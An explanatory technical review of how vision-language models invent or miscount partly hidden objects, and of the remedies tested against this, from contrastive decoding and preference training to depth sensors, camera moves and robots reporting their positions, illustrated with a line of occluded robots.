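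### Contrasting the real picture with a distorted one

Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed adjusting these scores to remove the effect of the prior. Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model twice, once with the real picture and once with a copy full of random noise. A word that scores well even with the noisy copy probably owes its score to expectation. The adjusted score is

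(1 + a) × score with the real picture − a × score with the distorted picture

where a sets the strength of the contrast, and Leng and colleagues normally used a = 1.

Adding more noise to a picture of a black banana lowered the model's probability for "black", and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the colours it had learned to associate with bananas. In further tests with noisy pictures, models became more likely to invent common objects and objects that often appear with those in the scene.

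Suppose three robots are in a line, the camera is at 1 m, and the prompt mentions a team of five. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Real picture | Distorted picture | Adjusted score, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "five" | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| "three" | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

When noise covers the robots, the score for "three" drops by a full point because it depended on the picture, while the score for "five" barely changes because it comes from the prompt. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "five" falls from 60 to 38 per cent and the answer changes to "three".

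Only the difference between the two losses matters. Write Δ for the amount by which noise lowers a word's score. Contrast then changes the lead of "three" over "five" by

a × (Δ_three − Δ_five) = 1 × (1.0 − 0.1) = 0.9

which turns a deficit of 0.4 into a lead of 0.5. If the distorted picture gives the same scores as the real one, or lowers both by the same amount, the lead doesn't change.

We should expect no useful change when the rear robots are wholly hidden, because noise cannot remove evidence that was never there. But noise does blur the front robot, which can make the error worse. Suppose "five" scores 2.0 and "one" scores 1.5 with the real picture from 0.3 m, because the model recognises a robot and infers a group. With noise, the model no longer recognises the robot, so "five" drops to 1.2 and "one" to 1.0. The adjusted scores are 2.8 and 2.0, so the wrong answer's lead has grown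 from 0.5 to 0.8. Contrast favours any answer that depends on the picture, including a false one that the model inferred from something visible.

Leng and colleagues also added a cutoff called the adaptive plausibility constraint. It removes every word whose probability given the real picture is less than a fraction b (normally 0.1) of the most probable word's. This prevents the subtraction from promoting nonsense, but it also preserves mistakes the model is confident about. If the model gives the wrong answer "five" a probability of 0.95 and the correct answer "two" 0.05, the cutoff is 0.095, so "two" is removed even if the subtraction would strongly favour it.

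### Where the gains came from

Leng and colleagues reported gains on POPE of up to 7.4 points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that such gains have little to do with hallucination, and give two other explanations.

First, VCD makes models answer "yes" more often. On POPE's random questions about COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open VLM, answered "yes" 39.2 per cent of the time, although the correct share was 50 per cent. VCD raised this to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On adversarial questions about another collection, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0 per cent. VCD raised this to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

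The shift happens because noise does not have the effect VCD assumes. Given noisy COCO photographs, the model answered "yes" only 28.2 per cent of the time, presumably because it could no longer make out the objects. Subtracting this tendency to say "no" makes the model more likely to say "yes". To show that the shift had little to do with seeing, Yin and colleagues told the model to answer "yes" if possible. For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, this raised accuracy on the random COCO questions from 86.7 to 90.2 per cent, compared with 89.2 for VCD. VCD could therefore push a model towards "yes" on a question such as "Is there a second robot?", whatever the camera height.

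The second explanation is the cutoff. Leng and colleagues' baseline used sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent, so sampling produces the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12 per cent, which removes "yes". The result is the same as greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable word.

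Yin and colleagues tested the cutoff without any contrast on the three sets of GQA questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cutoff alone improved accuracy by 1.6 points on the random questions, 1.3 on the popular ones and 1.2 on the adversarial ones, compared with 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3 for full VCD. It therefore accounts for almost all of the gain on the popular and adversarial questions, but only a little over half on the random ones. The extra gain on the random questions came with a rise in "yes" answers from 45.6 to 52.5 per cent.

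Bendre and colleagues extended the comparison to captions and newer models. The table shows CHAIR-S, in per cent, for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD, including the cutoff | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
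| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast to the cutoff made hallucination more common in all three models. Greedy decoding, which needs no second run of the model, did best.

They also looked at how the contrast changed individual answers. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 257 questions about absent objects and 3,453 about present ones. VCD raised the score of "yes" for 96.5 per cent of the first group, where a useful correction would have lowered it. The average rise was 3.32, against 3.60 for the correct answers. Adding the same constant to the score of "yes" on every question worked better than any of the three contrastive methods they tested. A linear probe could read from the model's internal vectors whether the object was present, but the contrast did not use this information. This part of the study covers only one early model.

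*CONCOR* is the closest thing to a reply, and it supports only some contrastive methods. Chen, Li and colleagues gave models 2,000 COCO photographs with five possible objects each and measured how the contrast changed the lead of true objects over false ones, before any cutoff. In all eight combinations of four models and two question formats, VCD was no more accurate than the ordinary model, while two methods that distort the visual tokens instead of the picture were more accurate. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative tokens in the distorted run, and AvisC chooses tokens by how much attention they receive.

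With LLaVA-1.5-7B and one true object per question, accuracy was 71.1 per cent without contrastive decoding, 69.2 with VCD, 81.5 with SID and 83.1 with AvisC. Changes in individual answers are better evidence of correction than a growing average lead, because a distorted run that gave every option the same score would also widen the lead of whichever answer was already ahead. AvisC corrected 255 wrong answers and spoiled 15 right ones, SID corrected 288 and spoiled 81, and VCD corrected 62 and spoiled 100. Tripling the strength of the contrast raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2 per cent but lowered that of SID and VCD.

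SID's advantage has not carried over to captions. In Yin and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, SID raised CHAIR-S from 21.6 to 24.9 per cent, and VCD raised it to 25.4 per cent. Neither they nor Bendre and colleagues tested AvisC, so it remains the most promising of these methods.

How many objects a model misses depends on the method. In a yes-or-no test in *CONCOR*, the ordinary model missed 25.6 per cent of present objects and accepted 8.1 per cent of absent ones. VCD reduced the misses to 23.4 per cent but raised the false acceptances to 10.4 per cent. AvisC reduced both, to 24.0 and 7.0 per cent. None of these tests varied how much of an object was hidden, so they do not show how AvisC would perform when only a 10-pixel strip of a robot is visible.

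Greedy decoding is the one cheap improvement on which the evidence agrees, but it does not help when the favourite answer is wrong.

### Editing the model's internal vectors

Contrastive decoding changes the scores at the end of the model. A different approach is to change the vectors from which the model computes them. Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them*, do this by having the model's own caption drawn as a picture:

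1. The VLM describes the original picture, I.
2. An image generator draws a new picture, I′, from that description. If the caption mentions an invented bird, the new picture will probably contain a bird.
3. The VLM's image encoder and connector turn both pictures into vectors, f(I) and f(I′).
4. The VLM describes the original again. This time, the software edits the vector K of each visual token at an early layer of the language model:

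K′ = K + α f(I) − β f(I′)

The second term strengthens the content of the original picture, and the third weakens the content of the drawing. Shi and colleagues set α and β to 0.1. When the caption is accurate, the two pictures should have similar content, so the terms should largely cancel.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method lowered CHAIR-S from 53.0 to 47.8 per cent. Recall, the share of objects in the photographs that the captions mentioned, fell from 81.0 to 80.1 per cent. In the same comparison, VCD lowered CHAIR-S to 48.7 per cent, but its recall fell to 77.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues used the same decoding settings for every method, so a switch to greedy decoding should not explain their gain. However, they took some of the figures for competing methods from another paper.

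Results on other models were uneven. CHAIR-S fell from 22.4 to 6.6 per cent on LLaVA-NeXT-7B but only from 57.4 to 56.4 per cent on InstructBLIP-7B, where CHAIR-I rose slightly. LLaVA-NeXT's captions also became 29 per cent shorter, although the paper says the gains did not sacrifice caption length, and its recall fell from 64.4 to 60.2 per cent. Shorter captions may explain part of the improvement, since Zheng and colleagues found that invented objects tend to come late in a description.

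Stronger editing similarly reduces both hallucination and recall. With α and β at 0.12, CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to 40.2 per cent and recall to 76.0. With only the negative term, the model often repeated itself or described a single object.

The method looks promising for the low camera. If the model reports five robots, the generator will probably draw five, and the edit will weaken whatever distinguishes that drawing from the real picture of one. From 1 m, the same edit could do harm. The caption "five robots in a line" would be correct, but it doesn't specify that the robots block one another from the camera's view. The generator might draw five complete robots side by side, and subtracting them could weaken the thin strips that support the right count.

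Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on CHAIR, POPE and MME, a broader set of yes-or-no questions, and did not vary occlusion in them. The method barely changed MME's counting score (from 155.0 to 156.7) but raised its position score from 128.3 to 150.0. Each answer also requires a generated picture and a second description, and the delay may be too long for a moving robot.

### Training on better answers

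Unlike decoding and editing, training changes the model itself and can change what it tends to say. Preference training does this with pairs of answers to the same question. One answer is better, often because a person or a program has corrected the other's mistakes. For the picture from 0.3 m, the better answer could be "I see one robot; others may be hidden behind it" and the worse one "I see five robots".

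Direct preference optimisation, a common form of this training, minimises the loss

L = −log σ( c × [ log (p(better) / p₀(better)) − log (p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and c sets how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. At the start, p equals p₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the better answer three times as likely and the worse one a third as likely, the bracket equals log 9. With c = 0.5, the loss then falls to −log 0.75, or 0.29.

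The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. It would also be 0.29 if the better answer became half as likely and the worse one became one-eighteenth as likely. Training could then make "I see five robots" less likely without teaching the model to say what it can see, and some of the lost probability might go to "I see four robots".

If "others may be hidden" is the better answer in every training pair, the model can learn to say it without using the picture. One remedy is to add pairs in which the answer stays the same and the picture changes. Shi and colleagues describe a method of this type, V-DPO, for which Xie and colleagues (2024) made synthetic training data with both kinds of pair. For the robot line, "I see five robots" would be right for the picture taken from 1 m and wrong for the one taken from 0.3 m, so the model would have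 to use the picture to get both right.

The source of the corrections matters just as much. A simulator can produce thousands of pictures of robot lines, but the developer must count only the robots with visible pixels when marking answers. Counting every robot in the room would reward the hallucination. Automatic checks can avoid this problem if they work from the picture. ESREAL (Kim and colleagues, 2024) generates a picture from the model's caption, as the editing method does, but uses the mismatch with the original picture as feedback for training.

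Training to abstain can use a simpler loss. The developer writes the desired answer y for each picture v and question q, and training minimises

L = −log p(y | v, q)

For the low camera, y might be "The image doesn't show how many robots there are." Training of this kind seems necessary because most of the models in Lan and colleagues' study rarely chose "unknown". Alternatively, the developer can let the model answer freely and reward it using Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which penalizes a wrong answer more than an abstention.

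The model may learn to abstain too often. If the training set contained only pictures from 0.3 m, a model could reach a very low loss by never counting a line of robots, but it would be useless from 1 m, where it could have counted all five. The set therefore needs pictures from both heights, with an abstention as the answer at 0.3 m and a count at 1 m. Even then, training can only teach the model to separate pictures whose encodings differ. From 0.4 m, the strips of the four rear robots may be lost in encoding. A picture of five robots would then be encoded much like a picture of one, and the examples would pair nearly the same input with different answers. A model trained on them might learn to guess, or to abstain from both.

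### Prompting and fine-tuning on misleading scenes

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared training with prompting in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, which introduces MSIBench, a benchmark of "situational illusions". These are ordinary scenes whose appearance suggests the wrong physical state. In one picture, a mug full of milk seems to be upside down, and a model asked to put a straw in the mug plans to turn it over first. The benchmark contains 904 photographs and 3,723 tasks, which include true-or-false questions, open questions and 107 tasks that require a sequence of actions.

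Two of the benchmark's five causes of illusion are related to occlusion, though occlusion is not itself one of the five. Boundary ambiguity makes a viewer merge separate objects or split a single one. Perspective misalignment occurs when objects at different depths line up from a particular viewpoint. The benchmark also covers mistakes about quantity and about whether parts belong to the same object. In one example, which is very close to the "one long robot" mistake, a cat stands behind another and a model mistakes the rear cat's ear for the front cat's fur.

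On average, the models did best on boundary ambiguity and worst on scenes with an unusual viewing angle. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 85.5 per cent of the open questions correctly but produced a workable plan in only 63.6 per cent of the action tasks. The ten commercial configurations averaged 44.7 per cent on those tasks.

More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5's accuracy on action planning rose from 43.9 to 57.0 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 63.6 to 57.9 per cent with reasoning turned on.

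The researchers then wrote a three-step prompt that told a model to inspect the visual evidence, relate the relevant objects to one another, and only then work out the physical state of the scene. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (further training on correct answers) on open models. The 1,630 training tasks involved locating objects, describing scenes and planning actions, and were based on 600 of the benchmark's photographs and 400 from COCO. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on the benchmark's remaining 304 photographs. The table shows the average gain over the three kinds of task, in percentage points.

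| Model | Gain from the prompt | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.0 | – |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 4.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.5 | 14.9 |

The prompt helped commercial models more than small open ones, and it did not help on every task. Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.9 points on action planning, and Gemma 3 lost 3.3 on the open questions. One explanation is that an instruction to look carefully helps only a model that can already see the relevant detail.

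Fine-tuning gave larger gains, but the test favoured the fine-tuned models. Although the training tasks did not ask about illusions directly, more than half the training photographs came from the same collection of illusions as the test photographs, so the models may have learned to expect an illusion. The researchers could check this by training on the COCO photographs alone, or by testing the fine-tuned models on ordinary scenes where the obvious interpretation is correct.

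The results also do not show whether reducing hallucination makes the models overlook more real objects, because accuracy treats invented and overlooked objects as the same kind of error. A Gemini model drafted most of the questions and judged the open answers and plans, which may have helped Gemini 3.5 Flash in the ranking. This matters less for the gains, because they compare each model with itself.

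### Asking what is visible and what may be hidden

For the robot line, the simplest change is to replace the prompt "How many robots are there?" with "List what is visible, then what may be hidden." The new prompt lets the model report observations and inferences separately instead of giving a single number. This suggestion has not been tested, but several related results are relevant to it.

Removing false numbers from the prompt has the best support. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) isolates their effect by using only pictures in which the model had correctly counted the objects of a given kind. The researchers then asked the model to describe one to five more of those objects than the picture contained. Poor vision cannot fully explain a description of the extra objects, because the same model had already counted correctly. The paper includes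 examples in which models described the extra objects.

False descriptions in the prompt had a smaller effect in MSIBench, where some questions began with the misleading interpretation of the scene. This lowered the open models' average accuracy by about 3.5 points on both true-or-false and open-ended questions. The commercial models lost 2.2 points on true-or-false questions and gained 0.9 on open-ended ones.

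Hong and colleagues' study also gives some support for asking about visibility first. Models invented far less when asked a yes-or-no question about a missing detail than when asked to transcribe it. But the study did not test whether asking such a question first makes a model less likely to invent details in a later answer.

The second half of the new prompt also creates a risk, because it encourages the model to name things it can't see. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) used a VLM to describe the hidden parts of objects for an image generator to complete. The VLM sometimes included objects that suited the scene but were not in the picture. In the robot line, a model might add a charging dock or a human operator. Zheng and colleagues' finding that models start to invent when they run out of things to describe suggests the same risk.

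A more careful prompt would therefore limit the second list. It could ask the model to do the following:

- list each robot it can see and give its position in the picture;
- name any space that a visible object hides;
- say what may be in that space only if the picture or the instructions give a reason, and state the reason;
- write "unknown" for the total if the picture does not settle it.

From 0.3 m, a good answer would list one robot, name the floor behind it as hidden, and mention four more only if a work order mentioned them. A planning program could then treat the first robot as observed and check for the others by roll call. If the model repeated "five" in the first list, a separate detector could still check the positions it was required to give.

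From 1 m, the prompt might lead the model to put the fourth and fifth robots in the second list, although at least a third of each is visible. This would count towards the missed share, but it would be a less serious mistake than leaving them out, because the planner would still receive them as possible robots.

To test the idea, researchers could give the same models both prompts with pictures of one, two and five robots taken from both heights, and ask after the first prompt which of the reported robots are in view. If the new prompt lowered the share of false reports at 0.3 m and left the share of missed robots at 1 m unchanged, the models would be separating observation from inference. If the share of missed robots rose as the share of false reports fell, the prompt would only have made the models more reluctant to report robots, much as VCD made models more willing to say "yes".

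## Detectors, depth sensors, second viewpoints and the robots' own position reports

Retraining a VLM or changing its prompt does not change the picture it receives. Engineers can also run a specialised detector on that picture, add a depth sensor, move the camera, or have the robots report their positions by radio. A detector only makes better use of the same pixels, so it can find a robot when a thin strip of it is visible but not when it is completely hidden. A new viewpoint or a radio message can supply evidence missing from the first picture.

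### Checking the description against the same picture

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. A segmentation model produces a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. With the camera at 1 m, 25 to 70 pixels of each rear robot's height are visible, so either tool could give the VLM five separate regions to describe.

The strips visible from 0.4 m are much thinner, but software can crop the picture around them and enlarge the crop before encoding. At four times the size, the second robot's 10-pixel strip is 40 pixels high, taller than one merged token in Qwen3-VL. The fifth robot's strip grows from 3.6 to 14 pixels. Enlargement adds no detail, so it helps only when the camera recorded the strip clearly and the encoder would otherwise blur it.

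A detector can also check a description after the VLM has written it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, introduced an early system of this kind, which needs no retraining. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes its five stages. Applied to the sentence "There are five robots", they would work roughly as follows:

1. Pick out the main object in the sentence, "robot".
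2. Write questions about it, such as how many robots there are.
3. Answer the questions with specialist models. One of these is Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever object a short phrase names.
4. Turn the answers into a list of claims, such as "one robot, at this position".
5. Rewrite the sentence to agree with the list, and attach the evidence.

This list does not record relations between objects, so it cannot be used to check whether the third robot stands behind the second. A successor, *RelCheck* (2026), adds a scene graph (a network of objects and the relations between them) and geometric checks. It also argues for using outside tools, because a model that criticises its own answer probably has the same visual weakness that caused the mistake.

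*Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) uses a small trained model to compare a picture with its description and mark each unsupported word, including counts, with a probability. A second module then corrects the description. This method could flag the word "five", but the small model might have learned the same expectations as the VLM it checks.

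Checking also takes time. According to *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), methods that detect and then correct errors need three to five sequential model calls per description. If each call took one second, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 1.5 to 2.5 m before the correction was ready.

### Why a missing detection may mean nothing

Suppose the detector finds one robot and the checking system changes "I see five robots" to "I see one robot". The new sentence is correct for an image taken from 0.3 m away. If the system instead writes "There is one robot", it has replaced one unsupported claim about the room with another.

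How much a missing detection tells us depends on whether the detector could have found the robot. Take a single robot that may be standing behind the first, with a prior probability of 0.7. Suppose that from 1 m the detector would find it 95 per cent of the time, and that it reports a robot that isn't there 5 per cent of the time. If it reports nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(robot | no detection) = (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.11

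From 0.4 m, the detector might find the thin strip only 60 per cent of the time, and the probability is 0.50. From 0.3 m, the detector receives the same picture whether or not the robot is there, so the probability stays at 0.7. These detection rates are invented, but the result from 0.3 m holds for any detector.

A system can limit its updates to what the camera's current view covers. *HuG* (2026), a humanoid robot system, stores the probability that the target is visible from each camera direction and height. When the object detector Grounding DINO returns a score, HuG updates only the camera poses that the current view covers. *AREA3D* (2025), a system for building three-dimensional models of scenes, traces each line of sight until it hits a surface. It doesn't count the space behind that surface as observed, so its uncertainty there stays high. A robot database that followed this rule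 would not delete four robots just because the first robot hid them from a scan.

### Leaving distance to a depth sensor

A depth sensor measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, tested whether robots should get distances from such a sensor instead of from a VLM. They photographed 151 arrangements of one to five objects on a tabletop. They then photographed each arrangement again with printed markers to get the true positions, and did not show these second pictures to the models.

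In the baseline, six VLMs each received the colour picture and had to name the objects, locate them and estimate their distances. In the alternative, the VLM first listed the objects it could see, and the segmentation model SAM 3 found the pixels of each. The VLM then named each masked object, while the depth sensor supplied the distance. For object j with mask M_j, the distance was

d_j = median of the valid depth readings inside M_j

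The researchers also tried Depth Anything 3, a model that predicts distance from the colour picture alone. The table shows results averaged across the six VLMs. SAM 3 provided the masks for the lower two rows.

| Source of the distance | Median error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 192.0 mm | 272.0 mm |
| Masks and predicted depth | 71.3 mm | 131.5 mm |
| Masks and depth sensor | 12.1 mm | 96.8 mm |

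GPT-5.4 named slightly fewer of the objects with the masks (94.1 per cent) than by itself (95.9 per cent). The root mean squared error gives extra weight to large mistakes, so the 96.8 mm in the last row means that the sensor-based method still made some. The masks improved image positions less consistently than distances. GPT-5.4's median position error fell only from 16.8 to 15.2 pixels, and its root mean squared error rose from 48.6 to 77.9 pixels.

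The results are good evidence for measuring distance separately, but they don't show that this reduces hallucination. Saccon and colleagues scored the share of real objects that a model named, so invented objects did not lower the score. They did not vary occlusion, and they matched each prediction to a real object by its name, which would not work for five objects all named "robot".

In the robot line, a depth sensor would help most from 1 m. Its readings jump by half a metre at each boundary between robots, which makes it hard to mistake five robots for one long one. They also prevent the system from mistaking a partly hidden robot for a whole one farther away, because it doesn't have to infer distance from apparent size.

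From 0.4 m, the benefit of a depth sensor depends on the mask and the sensor's resolution. If the segmentation model merges the line into a single mask 175 pixels high, the first robot fills 150 of those pixels, so the median depth is 2 m and the result leaves out the other four robots. Software would have to look for jumps in depth inside the mask to find them. The depth picture may also be coarser than the colour picture, as in Saccon and colleagues' data, where it was 640 pixels wide and the colour picture was 1,920. At a third of the resolution, the second robot's strip would be about three pixels high and the fifth's about one.

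From a height of 0.3 m, a depth sensor measures 2 m to the front of the first robot and nothing beyond it. That distance still helps the system work out which part of the floor the robot hides.

### How far the camera has to move

The simplest way to see behind the first robot is to look from the side. Model the robots as upright cylinders of width w, with their centres a distance d apart, and view them from far away at an angle A to the line. Two neighbouring centres then appear d sin A apart across the view. Each cylinder looks w wide from every direction, so the outlines separate when

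d sin A ≥ w

For w = 0.3 m and d = 0.5 m, sin A must be at least 0.6, so A must be at least about 37 degrees. At smaller angles, each robot's nearer neighbour covers part of it and leaves a vertical strip d sin A wide visible. The table shows the width of this strip for a camera at robot height, which can't see over the nearer robots.

| Angle to the line | Width of visible strip | Share of each rear robot visible |
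|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 5° | 0.04 m | 15% |
| 10° | 0.09 m | 29% |
| 20° | 0.17 m | 57% |
| 30° | 0.25 m | 83% |
| 37° | 0.30 m | 100% |

The camera in the running example is close to the robots, so its angle to the line differs from robot to robot. If it moves straight sideways from its starting point, the front two robots appear fully separate after about 1.7 m and the rear two after about 2.8 m. A move of about 1.2 m uncovers at least half of each robot, and counting them doesn't require full separation. Closer spacing makes the task harder. If the robots touch (d = w), only a view at right angles to the line shows each one whole.

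These figures assume that the line's existence and direction are known. From 0.3 m the system has neither piece of information, so it must choose a move that would uncover hidden space in general.

*HuG* scores each possible viewpoint by adding up the probability of seeing the target from there, then subtracting a penalty for moving the camera and another for looking again at what it has already covered. Suppose rising to 1 m has a 0.6 chance of revealing a second robot and a movement penalty of 0.2, while staying at 0.3 m has a 0.1 chance and a repetition penalty of 0.15. The scores are 0.4 and −0.05, so the robot should rise. The humanoid in *HuG* changes its camera's height by squatting or standing up.

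Other systems use a VLM to check whether the view is good enough. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the model checks whether the target is clearly visible and free from significant occlusion. If not, it picks a direction such as left, above or closer, and the robot moves and tries again until the view is good enough or it reaches its viewpoint limit. In *Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision* (2026), Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues train a smaller model to predict how answerable a question would be after each possible camera movement, so the robot doesn't have to generate images of the future views.

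Both methods rely on a VLM to judge which questions can be answered from a view, and VLMs have been poor at noticing occlusion. The picture from 0.3 m shows one complete, unobstructed robot, so a model could easily judge it sufficient for counting the robots.

A generated view cannot replace a real one. In *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a model receives an occluded front view, generates a second view of the scene and uses both to choose a robot's actions. This may help when the visible parts constrain what is hidden. From 0.3 m, however, the model would have to rely on its prior for the number of robots in the generated view, and a planner might treat that view as a second observation.

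### Sending another robot to look

*Co-GLANCE* combines most of these steps in a working system. Its drone flies at about 10 m with its camera tilted down at roughly 45 degrees, and a four-legged Spot robot carries a camera about half a metre above the ground.

The system first has to find spaces that the drone cannot see into. To create training data, the researchers had ChatGPT-5.4 name objects that hide such spaces in the drone's pictures. Grounding DINO and a segmentation model turned the names into masks, and ChatGPT-5.4 then removed bad masks and suggested missing ones. It also labelled each hidden space by whether the ground robot, either robot or both robots would have to inspect it. The researchers used more than 10,000 of these masks to train a small segmentation model, which runs on the drone without a network connection.

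The next step decides which outputs to trust. The researchers took detections with known answers and looked for a confidence threshold λ that satisfies

P(correct | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate they were willing to accept. Because a small sample can look better than it is, they compared α with an upper bound on the error rate, calculated so that the guarantee holds with 90 per cent probability. For detecting people, α was 20 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5065 the error rate in the calibration sample was 7.4 per cent and its upper bound 17.9 per cent, so the threshold passed.

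A detection below the threshold triggers a request for a closer look. The system also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It chooses the cutoff for including a label so that the set contains the right one at least 80 per cent of the time.

A route planner then assigns the hidden spaces to the two robots. It weights the ground robot's travel ten times as heavily as the drone's because the ground robot is slower and the terrain limits it. When it is unclear which robot should inspect a space, the system sends both. For an uncertain detection, the ground robot approaches and reports its own detection, and the process repeats until a detection passes the threshold.

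The researchers tested the small model on 199 hand-drawn masks from 34 pictures that it had not seen in training.

| Measure | VLM | VLM with self-review | *Co-GLANCE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted hidden spaces that were real | 45.8% | 48.9% | 68.0% |
| Share of real hidden spaces found | 54.3% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| Correct choice of robot | 69.4% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

In two outdoor trials with 12 hidden spaces in total, *Co-GLANCE* scored 7.5 out of 12 for finding them and 7.5 for choosing the robot. The VLM baseline scored 6 and 5.5. The paper reports these differences as improvements of 25 and 36 per cent, but the percentages are relative and the test was very small. An expert with the correct masks scored 12 on both.

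The difference in speed is more convincing. The small model took 37 milliseconds per picture on the drone's computer, while the VLM pipeline took more than 13 seconds on a workstation with a cloud connection. That time includes about two rounds of self-review on average, but the VLM's first pass alone took about 4 seconds.

Abstention reduced the error rate for detecting people from 36 to 20 per cent, but the system withheld judgement on half of the detections. The test set contained only 30 detections, so the 20 per cent represents 3 errors among the 15 that the system accepted.

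The guarantee assumes that new scenes resemble the calibration data, so a warehouse full of small robots would need its own calibration. It also covers only the detections the system makes. A wholly hidden robot produces none, so there is no low confidence score to trigger a second look. The system has to detect the hidden space instead, and it missed about three in ten of these spaces.

The drone, looking down at 45 degrees, could see every robot in the line whole if the robots were 30 centimetres tall and 20 centimetres deep, with their centres 50 centimetres apart. Each robot would hide 30 centimetres of floor behind it, which is the length of the gap to the next robot.

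### Combining what several cameras see

A robot with several views of an object needs a way to choose among them or combine them. In *More Views, More Problems?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026) moved a camera on a robot arm around individual tools and 3D-printed copies of tools. VLMs described each object from a fixed position above it and from points on a surrounding hemisphere. The researchers compared the fixed view's score with the best and average scores from the other views, and with the score of a single description that GPT-4.1 composed from all the captions.

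For Qwen2.5-VL, the best view beat the fixed one on up to 70 per cent of the real tools. The model described one object as metal tongs from above, but correctly as metal tweezers from a better angle. Averaging often scored lower than the fixed view, and the composed description usually scored between the average and the best view. On the 3D-printed objects, which lacked the usual colours and textures, combining captions could make the description worse. For example, GPT-4.1 combined several poor captions of a wing nut into "Black three-blade boat propeller".

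The best view's score is an upper limit on what a robot could achieve, because Tavella and colleagues picked that view afterwards by comparing the captions with the correct description. They also averaged the scores of separate captions rather than combining the captions into one. The averages therefore show what a robot could expect from a view picked at random, and are weaker evidence against multi-view methods than they appear.

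Giving one VLM all the pictures may work better than merging captions. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to judge whether a robot arm had completed a step. Its accuracy was 72 per cent with one camera and 83 per cent with several, when each picture entered the model separately. When the researchers tiled the pictures into a single image, accuracy was only 74 per cent, which they attribute to visual clutter.

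Neither study involved identical objects hiding one another. When objects look alike, it is harder to tell whether two views show the same one. Suppose a camera on the left shows two robots in the line and a camera on the right shows three. The total could be three, four or five, depending on how many robots appear in both views, and the captions do not give that number. If the camera positions are known, the system can convert the detections into positions on the floor and merge those that coincide. With robots half a metre apart, an error of 12 mm would rarely cause confusion, but two errors of 192 mm in opposite directions could make neighbouring robots look like the same one.

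### What the robots can report

The hidden robots can also send position reports and shared observations. A position report gives a robot's own location, which it might get from wheel rotation, a map or a positioning system. A shared observation describes what a robot's sensors detect around it. Four position reports would supply exactly the information that the picture taken from 0.3 m lacks. A shared observation from the second robot could also report another robot directly behind it, even if the third robot's radio had failed.

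*Latent Telepathy* (Wang, Zheng and Wu, 2026) compared these kinds of message in a simulated arena. One robot, the navigator, had to choose between two corridors, one of which contained a hazard that its camera could not see. A stationary scout could see the hazard and sent the navigator a message. The researchers kept the receiver and the delay the same for every kind of message and measured how often the navigator chose the clear corridor.

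| Content of the scout's message | Clear corridor chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 49.6% |
| Scout's position | 48.4% |
| Scout's planned path | 47.7% |
| Scout's full camera picture | 81.9% |
| 64 numbers that summarise the picture | 99.7% |
| The correct answer | 98.8% |

The 64 numbers came from an image encoder that both robots already carried. The navigator learned to use them through rewards for completing the task, without being given their meanings. Each message also included the scout's position relative to the navigator, because the researchers had found that a summary of a view was useless to the receiver without the sender's location.

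The poor result for position messages is weak evidence about position reports in general. The scout never moved, so its position could not reveal which corridor was blocked, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But in the robot line, the robots' positions are the missing fact. The experiment does show that a message has to include the fact needed, and that a compact summary of a view can include it.

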